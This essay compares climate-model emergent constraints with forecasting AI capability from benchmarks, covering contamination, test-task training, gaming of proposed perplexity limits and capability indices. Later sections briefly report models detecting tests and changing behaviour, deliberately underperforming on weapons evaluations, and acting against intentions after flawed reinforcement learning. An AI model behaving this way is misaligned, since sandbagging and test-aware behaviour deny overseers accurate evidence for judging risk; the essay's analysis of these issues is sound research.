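Models also share structure because much of it is correct. Williamson and colleagues compared the climate to a container of gas. Describing every molecule would take an enormous number of variables, yet pressure, volume and temperature obey one simple law. Climate models likewise calculate millions of quantities, but global temperature may follow a simple energy balance. All the models use well-tested equations of motion and conserve energy, so a shared relationship between two large-scale quantities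 would not be surprising. If the relationship follows from that physics, it should hold for the Earth too.

This is a good reply when the relationship depends on the well-tested part of the models. The two-layer example shows its limits, since both simple climates conserve energy but differ in how early warming relates to later warming. Researchers therefore need to determine whether a relationship comes from established physics or from a shared approximation. A simple theory that fits the models cannot settle this. Williamson and colleagues themselves warn that a parameterisation may resemble the simple theory more closely than it resembles reality. The theory and the models would then agree because they share a simplification.

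Adding a missing process to some of the models is a better test. In the tropical carbon relationship, two models that included a nitrogen cycle lay close to the line formed by models without one. This is encouraging, though two models are too few to rule out much.

Even a correct relationship can give a biased estimate if another error in the models offsets an error in the predictor. For example, Williamson and colleagues note that many models underestimate how much rain evaporates from leaves before reaching the ground. Modellers may compensate by making the simulated plants release too much water from the soil. If a constraint used the water released by plants as its predictor, an accurate measurement from real vegetation would lead to the wrong point on the line fitted to the models.

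### Three targets for AI predictions

Language models share a great deal of structure as well. Whether this helps a prediction depends on whether the target shares that structure too.

The easiest target to predict is another model of the same kind, with benchmark scores inside the range of the data. Exchangeability requires that, given those scores, nothing else known about the model is a reason to expect it to land above or below the curve. Sometimes the developer's name is such a reason. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability implied, so anyone predicting coding scores from general capability alone should not treat a new Claude model as exchangeable with the rest. Adding another coding benchmark to the predictors, or adjusting separately for each model family, could restore exchangeability. Structure shared by the compared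 models helps the prediction here because the new model has it too.

A stronger future model, or one trained by a new method, differs from the others in a way known beforehand. Treating it as exchangeable with them assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data and that the new method changes the target by as much as the change in benchmark scores implies. Neither is guaranteed, so the forecast needs a discrepancy term, whose size AI researchers can estimate from past forecasts. Suppose a formula typically misses by 4 points on models from its own generation and by 6 points on models from the next. If the two sources of error are independent, the change of generation contributes √(6² − 4²), or about 4.5 points. The larger errors on the first reasoning models are real data of this kind.

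Climate scientists have no such record for the Earth. But the AI record is a good guide only if the next change in training is no more disruptive than earlier ones. It is also a weaker guide to models far beyond the data, where an error in the slope matters more.

Performance in real use is the target most like the Earth. The quantity of interest is no longer a test score, so even if all the language models are exchangeable with one another, exchangeability must also hold between the benchmark and the workplace. This means that swapping the tasks, the users and the standard of success between the two wouldn't change what someone expected to happen. Real work often lacks both the complete descriptions and the automatic marking that benchmark tasks usually have.

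In a METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in real work. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI for each task. Most used a coding tool with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet could solve more than 60 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by itself. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

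The benchmark correctly measured whether a model could produce code that passed a set of tests. But in the workplace, the programmers already knew their projects well, their code had to meet standards that no test checked, and they spent time writing instructions and correcting the results. These differences were large enough that using a model slowed the programmers down, when it had been expected to save them time.

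Those models are now far out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later in 2025, programmers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included zero. Some participants also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the saving look smaller than it was.

With trials like these, AI researchers can measure a discrepancy that climate scientists can only judge. But two trials are far too few to fit a line relating benchmark scores to time saved, and a result for experienced programmers may not apply to beginners or to other jobs. Developers have also usually released stronger models by the time a trial is finished. For the most dangerous capabilities, researchers cannot run trials of real use, so they too must judge the size of the discrepancy.

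## What happens when models are built to score well on the predictor

Training a model to do well on a benchmark is fairly easy, but training it to do well in a trial with real programmers is difficult. Developers also know in advance which benchmarks customers and forecasters will look at. A formula fitted to models that weren't optimised for a benchmark may therefore fail once developers start optimising for it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

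A correlation between predictor and target can collapse in three ways. The models may become so similar in the predictor that little variation is left to correlate. The predictor may rise without a change in the cause it shared with the target. Or someone may change the target directly without changing the predictor. Forecasters should care which has happened, because the first does little harm to a forecast and the other two can ruin it.

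### A narrower range

Suppose that a predictor and a target have a correlation of r, and that the predictor's standard deviation then shrinks to a fraction u of its old value. If the regression line and the scatter around it stay the same, the new correlation is

r_new = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

If the original correlation is 0.8 and the predictor's spread is cut to 30 per cent of its original value, the correlation falls to 0.24/√0.4176, or about 0.37. The share of the target's variance that the predictor accounts for falls from 64 per cent to 14 per cent, although the relationship between them has not changed. With thirty models, the p-value rises from less than 0.000001 to about 0.04.

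The old line still predicts as well as it did, because the models lie no farther from it. The target's standard deviation has fallen by about 35 per cent, so there is also less uncertainty to remove. But a new line fitted to the new models alone has a much less certain slope. The slope's standard error is s/(σ_x·√(M − 1)), where σ_x is the predictor's spread across M models, so it more than triples when σ_x falls to 30 per cent of its original value. An analyst who finds a weak correlation in the new models may wrongly conclude that the original relationship was a fluke. It is fairer to keep the old line and check how far the new models fall from it.

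The gaps between OpenAI models' MMLU scores have shrunk. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 spanned 54 points, but Understanding AI reports 88.7 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, less than 4 points above GPT-4. Developers have since stopped reporting the score. With scores this close, a weak correlation between MMLU and some harder task among recent models would be little evidence of whether knowledge matters for that task.

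The formula assumes that models whose predictor values became similar also became similar in whatever drives the target. Whether they did depends on how their builders changed the predictor values.

### Tuning climate models

Modellers tune a climate model until, for example, the simulated planet neither gains nor loses energy over a long run under pre-industrial conditions. According to Williamson and colleagues, modellers often find that improving one component makes the whole simulation worse, because the old error had been offsetting an error elsewhere. The fit recovers only once they improve the second component too.

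In the invented example with twenty models, the standard deviation was 0.3 for the predictor and 0.78 K for ECS. Suppose every group learns of the constraint and brings its predictor closer to the satellite value, cutting the predictor's spread to 0.09. If the groups do this by simulating low clouds more realistically, their models move along the fitted line, and the spread in ECS falls to 0.53 K. If they instead adjust something that affects the satellite comparison but not the response to carbon dioxide, the spread in ECS stays at 0.78 K, and the remaining differences in the predictor come from the tuning and don't correlate with ECS. The correlation drops in both cases, so an analyst has to look at the spread in ECS to tell them apart.

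Williamson and colleagues had a slightly different worry, that modellers might tune the target. A group may not want to publish a projection outside the range that earlier constraints support, and may choose its parameterisations accordingly, perhaps without noticing. Their example is land carbon. Adding a nitrogen cycle to a model should reduce the carbon that plants take up in future, because a shortage of nitrogen limits growth. A group that wanted to stay in line with a constraint derived from models without a nitrogen cycle could offset the reduction by making plants respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. The new models would then repeat the error of the old ones, and their agreement would appear to confirm the constraint.

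They added that they had not yet seen such a loss of spread. Most of the evidence since then also suggests no such loss. The ECS range is wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. The spread in the models' spring snow feedbacks stayed about the same in CMIP6, although the snow constraint had been public since 2006 and the models' main error seems to come from a prescribed albedo that would be easy to change. For most of the constraints that weakened in CMIP6, no one has shown that modellers tuned for them.

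Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) openly tuned their model's climate sensitivity, as they describe in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match With Instrumental Record Warming by Reducing Its Climate Sensitivity*. They aimed for an ECS of about 3 K, mainly by changing the cloud feedbacks, because a more sensitive version would have warmed too much over the historical period. This is fairly harmless for a constraint based on past warming, since a weaker cloud feedback lowers past and future warming together and the model moves along the constraint's line. If they had strengthened the cooling from air pollution instead, the simulated past would have matched observed temperatures just as well, but ECS would have stayed too high. A model tuned in either way is no longer independent evidence that the observed warming implies a moderate sensitivity, because the modellers used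 that warming to build it.

Tuning climate models does not change satellite observations of the Earth, so an emergent constraint derived from older, untuned models remains as reliable as it was. In AI, however, developers have usually optimised the same system whose capability somebody wants to predict.

### Practising for the test

A language model can fail a multiple-choice question that it could answer in another format, because its training data included few questions followed by four lettered options and it doesn't reply with a letter. A small amount of training on similar questions fixes this. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, because the developer uses only knowledge of what the test is like, never the test questions.

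One study compared more than 50 pretrained models to see whether those released after November 2023 outperformed older ones trained with the same compute. The newer models led by roughly 7 percentage points on MMLU and by more than twice that on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same large set of practice material for each benchmark and tested them again. The newer models' advantage essentially disappeared. Extra practice helps models much less if they have already practised, so the fine-tuning brought old and new models to about the same level of preparation. The most likely explanation for the original gap is therefore that the newer models had seen more material resembling the tests.

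The same treatment also changed the model size at which abilities seemed to appear. Small models that had scored no better than chance on MMLU scored above chance after practice, and the sudden jump at larger scale became a more gradual rise. Giving all models equal practice could therefore give forecasters a trend to extrapolate from models too small to have shown the jump.

A few points gained through practice distort a forecast more when the developer has practised for more of the benchmarks it uses. In Ruan and colleagues' formula for word problems, adding 7 points to Llama-2-7B's MMLU score raises its predicted GSM8K score only from 6.3 to 7.0 per cent, because MMLU is one of seven predictors. Adding 7 points to all seven raises the prediction to about 10 per cent, the same as if the model had really improved by that much.

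Equal practice is an imperfect remedy. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which practice material evaluators choose. Fine-tuning the same base model on different reasoning datasets can give substantially different scores. MMLU tests general knowledge, but the training data supplied with it mostly exercises reading comprehension. For a specialised benchmark, such as one on clinical decisions, evaluators would have to pay experts to write the practice questions. The paper proposes a form of test-time reinforcement learning that needs no training set.

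### Leaked questions and selected scores

Sometimes the training data contains the test questions or close variants of them. This can happen by accident, because developers collect text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test, it will score 60 per cent where it would otherwise have scored 50, or 92 per cent where it would have scored 90. Leaks therefore raise weak models' scores the most, which narrows the range of scores.

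*Task Contamination* (2023) was an early attempt to detect this directly. It searched the fine-tuning data of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both built on Meta's LLaMA, for examples of the test tasks. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 per cent higher on it than LLaMA. Alpaca's data contained none, and Alpaca scored 3.1 per cent higher than LLaMA. Thirty-three examples is very little training, so the comparison is suggestive, but the two datasets differed in many other ways that could have affected the scores.

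A developer watching only its own training measurements would not notice a leak. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the loss falls and benchmark accuracy rises exactly as they would if the model were really improving. To detect a leak, the developer needs a withheld version of the benchmark, questions written after the training data was collected, or a statistical test of whether a model has seen a particular text before. This argument does not establish how often leaks occur.

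Zhang and colleagues used the 2025 AIME mathematics competition to check whether leaks had inflated leading models' scores, and found no clear evidence that they had. A small inflation would be hard to detect on so short a test. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every impressive mathematics score comes from memorisation.

Scores can also be too high because developers choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Pimpale and colleagues had used Chatbot Arena ratings as a predictor. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a random error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would look about 20 points better than it was. New votes gradually correct this error. But if a variant won because people liked its style, its advantage would persist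 as new votes came in, because voters really do prefer it. That preference may have nothing to do with the capability a forecaster wants to predict.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, compared with under a third for 83 open-weight models combined. In an experiment, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled the predictor, its win rate on a set of similar prompts, without a matching gain in general capability as measured by MMLU.

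### Whether broad optimisation builds the capability

One could reply that this matters less as the number of benchmarks grows. A developer can easily learn the tricks of one multiple-choice test, but learning separate tricks for forty tests that cover programming, law, long documents and robot control takes much more work, and at some point it becomes easier to make the model generally better. In the translation and arithmetic example, a developer who had to raise scores in a hundred languages and every branch of mathematics might find that the only practical way was to build a larger model, and model size is the common cause that made the scores correlate.

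There is some evidence for this. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2025) gave 61 models equal practice on each of 24 benchmarks and found that the benchmarks then ranked the models much more consistently. This suggests that differences in practice had been hiding a real general ability, which benchmarks measure once those differences are gone. Observational scaling laws also made decent predictions for models whose developers were surely trying to do well on the benchmarks.

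The Llama-3-8B experiment is evidence against this claim, since fine-tuning on one instruction-following benchmark raised that score by 38 points and left mathematics unchanged. It does not refute the claim, which is about optimising for many benchmarks. But the claim also doesn't cover targets that are unlike every benchmark in the set, and developers mostly optimise for tasks that a program can mark. A model could become excellent at all of those tasks and remain poor at work that is hard to mark. The best check is a benchmark kept private until after the model is finished. If a developer's gains on public benchmarks carry over to the private one, the optimisation improved the model's general ability.

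### Removing the target from training

A developer can also deliberately lower a capability without changing the benchmark scores that predict it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

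An otherwise accurate formula fitted to models without such filtering would have predicted about 90 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and missed by 9.5 points. That error is large by the standards of BenchPress but small compared with the filtered model's 48-point improvement on its predecessor. On the logit scale, filtering removed a little over a quarter of the improvement expected without it. The rest presumably came from general skill in programming and reasoning, which the model learned from material unrelated to attacks.

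General benchmarks still predicted a dangerous capability fairly well after the developer had tried to filter it out, because the capability draws on skills that the developer wanted to keep. This is reassuring for forecasters but much less so for anyone relying on the filter. A narrower capability, such as knowing a particular laboratory procedure, might depend more on specific documents, so filtering could push a model much farther below the level that its benchmark scores predict.

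A prediction that ignores filtering is too high, so an evaluator who acts on it will take too many precautions. Practice for the predictor also makes the prediction too high. Practice for the target that leaves the predictors unchanged makes the prediction too low, which is the worse mistake when the capability is dangerous.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed to give one predictor a great deal of weight. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a version of the pretraining loss. If a model gives probability p_i to the i-th token of a text that has N tokens, then

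log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki prefers this measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that surprising new abilities mainly follow from getting better at it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki forecasts further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Developers would agree not to cross a certain value until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the current method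 of reading a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted shared limits so that cautious developers would not fall behind, and said that pausing some training in September had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They did not propose a first limit or say who would check compliance.

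The data Pachocki published with the proposal show both why the measure is attractive and where it fails. They cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so nine months at the new rate lower it more than the previous three years did. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss has no maximum score of the kind that made MMLU useless, though there must be some limit to how low it can fall.

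Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. A correlation between perplexity and capability calculated only on those models would be weak, partly because their perplexities barely differed and partly because reinforcement learning was raising capability in ways that perplexity does not measure. Mowshowitz also mentions a suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which is possible because OpenAI had little held-out text.

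Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's composite index.

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
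|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable of the two.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can very easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit would give developers a reason to do this, whereas on benchmarks they usually want scores that overstate a model's capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

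A milder trick would be to train a model to put a tenth of its probability, at every step, on a meaningless token that never occurs in the test text. All the other probabilities would fall by a tenth, which would add 0.105 to the log-perplexity. At the recent rate of progress, that would hide about eight months of improvement, and the developer could restore the model's full ability by blocking the token when the model is used.

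An auditor who could inspect the training would spot either trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have a legitimate purpose, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, because nobody could say for certain whether the developer was gaming the measure. Scores are hard to compare even when no developer is gaming the measure. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity of each token. Suppose two equally good models both have a total log loss of 910 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,750, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.52. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy if both developers used the same text.

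Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposes tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, alongside loss.

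The two sides partly agree. Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues note that he named four difficulties himself, including advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which would then get round the limit. They also expect developers to keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit forbids them to use, which could cause a sudden jump in capabilities if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still support the proposal because it would slow development and because developers could amend a flawed standard more easily than agree on a first one.

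Developers would have some of the same incentive to game Kaplan's alternatives. A developer could postpone the last round of reinforcement learning until after an assessment of overall capability, or leave out the tasks on which its model had improved most. Using several measures makes this harder, for the same reason that inflating one of seven benchmarks barely moved the prediction for Llama-2-7B, but only if no single change in training can shift all the measures at once.

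## How climate assessments and AI evaluators weigh the evidence

Kaplan's proposal to track several measures of AI capability does not specify how to combine them. Climate scientists have had to decide how to combine different kinds of evidence about ECS, because no single kind is enough to determine its value. Two large assessments reached similar ranges but treated emergent constraints differently.

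### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

The first assessment, *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), came from 25 scientists working under the World Climate Research Programme. It drew on the physics of individual feedbacks, the historical climate record, and the climates of the distant past to estimate the sensitivity that modellers get from the usual 150-year simulations. This sensitivity only approximates ECS, but across climate models it has a correlation of 0.95 with the warming simulated for this century under high emissions.

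For each line of evidence, they worked out a likelihood, or how probable the evidence would be at each possible sensitivity. They then multiplied the likelihoods together, along with a prior. A sensitivity that fits the physics of clouds but not the cooling of the last ice age therefore gets a low probability. As with combined constraints, the errors in one line have to be unrelated to the errors in the others.

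The physics of feedbacks alone gave a two-in-three range for climate sensitivity of 2.3 to 4.6 K, with a median of 3.1 K. Adding the other two lines of evidence narrowed the range to 2.6–3.9 K, a little over half as wide. The combined 90 per cent range was 2.3–4.7 K. When Sherwood and colleagues varied their assumptions, the two-in-three range stayed within 2.3–4.5 K and the 90 per cent range within 2.0–5.7 K. A sensitivity below 2 K was hard to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence. The strongest evidence against a value above 4.5 K came from the last ice age.

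The three lines of evidence are not completely independent, because Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to interpret all of them. Models showed, for example, that 20th-century warming could have been fairly weak even if the sensitivity was high. The researchers acknowledge that errors in this use of models could bias several lines of evidence in the same direction.

### Constraints on single feedbacks

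Sherwood and colleagues estimated the total cloud feedback by dividing it into six parts and assessing each separately. The table gives four of these parts in watts per square metre per degree, with uncertainties of one standard deviation.

| Change in clouds as the planet warms | Climate models | Review's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Area of high tropical storm clouds | Small; not trusted | −0.20 ± 0.20 |
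| Cloud cover over land | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.08 |
| Low cloud over mid-latitude oceans | 0.12 ± 0.08 | 0.12 ± 0.12 |
| Thickness of low cloud at high latitudes | Negative | 0.00 ± 0.10 |

These four add up to zero. The other two, a rise in the height of high clouds and a loss of low cloud over tropical oceans, account for the total of 0.45 ± 0.33.

In the second and third rows, the researchers kept the models' average but widened the uncertainty because the models simulate today's land climate and low marine clouds poorly. The added uncertainty serves the same purpose as a discrepancy term.

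For high-latitude clouds, Sherwood and colleagues used the emergent constraint that links brightening in warm spells to brightening under long-term warming. One satellite analysis implied a global feedback of −0.06 and another +0.07. They chose a central estimate of zero, although most models had simulated a negative feedback. The constraint therefore changed the central estimate for only one part of the cloud feedback.

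Sherwood and colleagues used a similar relationship to check whether they had missed a feedback. In CMIP5 models, the cloud feedback in year-to-year variability correlates with the feedback under long-term warming. Satellite records of the Earth's energy balance should therefore give a rough estimate of λ, the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming. The best studies put λ between 1.13 and 1.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the 1.30 ± 0.44 that Sherwood and colleagues obtained by adding up the feedbacks.

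The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because data from 2001 to 2013 gave an estimate of 1.18, but adding two more years lowered it to 0.27. Sherwood and colleagues considered the two values compatible, given their large uncertainties. They left their own estimate unchanged because they judged that the satellite check was a reason to narrow it and the risk of missing feedbacks was a reason to widen it.

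### Seventeen constraints left out of the main calculation

Sherwood and colleagues were much more cautious about constraints that estimate total sensitivity directly from today's climate. They listed 17, including Brient and Schneider's low-cloud reflection and Cox and colleagues' temperature variability, and recalculated them by ordinary regression on the combined CMIP3 and CMIP5 models. The central estimates ranged from 2.8 to 4.1 K and averaged 3.6 K.

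They first converted this evidence into an estimate of λ, because the predictors have more to do with feedbacks than with the forcing from carbon dioxide. The 17 estimates averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of only 0.14. Sherwood and colleagues nevertheless gave the combined evidence a standard deviation of 0.6, wider than the 0.44 from assessing the feedbacks one by one. They gave three reasons:

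- The discoverers may have chosen details of a predictor, perhaps without noticing, because those details improved its correlation with sensitivity.
- A constraint assumes that the models have no other errors or omissions that affect λ.
- Few of the constraints had a verified mechanism, and each used one property of today's climate to predict the sum of many feedbacks.

Using an uncertainty of 0.6 rather than 0.14 makes a large difference. Combining 1.01 ± 0.6 with the estimate from individual feedbacks, as if the two were independent, would change the two-in-three range for sensitivity from 2.3–4.6 K to about 2.6–4.7 K. With 0.14, the range would have been about 3.5–4.4 K, because the apparent agreement between 17 studies would have outweighed the evidence on individual feedbacks.

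Even with the wider uncertainty, Sherwood and colleagues left the constraints out of their main calculation and used them only in a sensitivity test. One reason was to avoid double counting, since some of the constraints rely on the same satellite observations of tropical low clouds that had already gone into the estimate of the low-cloud feedback. Dropping those constraints would not have removed the overlap entirely, because the rest still depend on the same climate models. They concluded that the two approaches were only partly independent. They also called their method of merging the 17 constraints ad hoc, since there was no established way to do it and Bretherton and Caldwell had only just made a first attempt.

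Sherwood and colleagues rejected another pattern among the models for similar reasons. Models with a stronger forcing from carbon dioxide tend to have feedbacks that lead to less warming per unit of forcing, which reduces the spread in sensitivity by about 0.6 K. Using this pattern would have given a narrower range, but nobody could explain it, and it seemed weaker in CMIP6.

The 17 constraints do not include those based on the last ice age, the warm period three million years ago or warming since 1970. Sherwood and colleagues discussed these with the historical and ancient evidence. This makes it easier to notice when two estimates rely on the same temperature record.

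The caution about the 17 constraints looks justified in hindsight, since most of those that Schlund and colleagues tested on CMIP6 weakened.

### The IPCC's separate line

The IPCC's sixth assessment (2021) gave emergent constraints a more prominent place. Its chapter on climate sensitivity gives them their own section, after process understanding, the instrumental record and past climates, and then makes a combined assessment. The best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3 °C, with a "likely" (two-in-three) range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

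That range is almost the same as Sherwood and colleagues' 2.6–3.9 K, so the different treatment of emergent constraints seems to have had little effect on the result. Both groups assessed much of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Treating emergent constraints as a separate line of evidence lets readers see what the method contributes. But it groups evidence by statistical method, while the errors mostly depend on the data and the physics. For example, a constraint based on recent warming has more in common with other estimates from the temperature record than with a constraint based on clouds. In *Statistical constraints*, lecture slides that cover both assessments, Ribes adds that every constraint uses the same limited collection of CMIP models as its training sample, so different constraints can share that sample's errors.

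Sherwood and colleagues' approach also has a drawback. Leaving out the 17 constraints discards any real information they contain, and they mostly favour sensitivities above 3 K. Even without them, the review's answer depends heavily on expert judgement. Someone had to decide that 0.08 was a reasonable uncertainty for clouds over land, and another panel might have chosen 0.05.

Still, the review shows how to follow Caldwell and colleagues' advice to constrain the individual feedbacks first. Scientists can treat a constraint on a single feedback as evidence about that feedback if they can check its mechanism. They then add up the feedbacks and combine the total with evidence that has different sources of error. A direct constraint on ECS is better used to check the result.

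### Capability indices inside AI companies

AI evaluators have no equally formal way to combine evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of the field, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It warns of an "evaluation gap", in which "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

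Another of its findings is that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports. This has no counterpart in climate science, because clouds do not change their behaviour when a satellite observes them. If a language model deliberately does badly on a test, its score is too low, and adding more models of the same kind to the regression will not correct it.

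Developers do use combined benchmark scores to answer a narrower question, whether AI progress has sped up because AI now helps with the research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, finds that AI research as a whole has not accelerated significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

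An index can show that progress has sped up, but not why. Google needed its records of compute and staff work to explain the high score, and outsiders cannot easily check that explanation. The company's account has also shifted. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

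METR came closer to weighing several lines of evidence when it examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. It compared benchmark results with data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that capability on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

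METR widened that interval after considering other analyses. Other reasonable ways to analyse the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. As in climate science, the choice of model population changed the answer, and the evaluators used judgement to set the range.

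The other evidence was most useful for identifying causes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anyone who disagrees with Sherwood and colleagues about clouds over land can change one number and recalculate the range, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can recalculate METR's estimate in this way.

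OpenAI has published more of its internal data. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not speed up as much, because research has other bottlenecks. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), presents OpenAI's own version of the capability index alongside data on researchers' time, agent use and experiments.

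### Predicted task lengths and real work

Outsiders can use such data to test whether an index predicts performance in real use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used models' scores on the Epoch index to predict the length of task they should complete 80 per cent of the time, then compared the predictions with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The predicted length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

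A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At roughly five index points per doubling, the models performed on real work as if they had scored 25 points lower, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the companies' data with a prediction of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September. The smaller ratios are fairer because each uses a prediction for the model in question. Dividing 26.7 hours by the larger ratios gives the internal figures, about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

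Those figures are surprisingly low, given that OpenAI said in September that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true if the system sometimes completes long tasks but often fails at short ones. Naam also discusses the objection that real requests may be unclear or impossible. If a quarter of them cannot be done as stated, even a perfect model could not reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks. The ratio therefore overstates how far the models' abilities fall short of the prediction. But anyone who used the index to forecast how much work AI would complete unaided would still have been badly wrong.

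### Direct tests and missing evidence

Google assesses each risk from dangerous capabilities separately. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon compares the model with capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The report also describes independent outside testing for the first three and discusses whether the model might have deliberately underperformed on weapons tests. A developer might reasonably run such tests earlier because of a high index score, but Google's procedure does not use the score in place of them.

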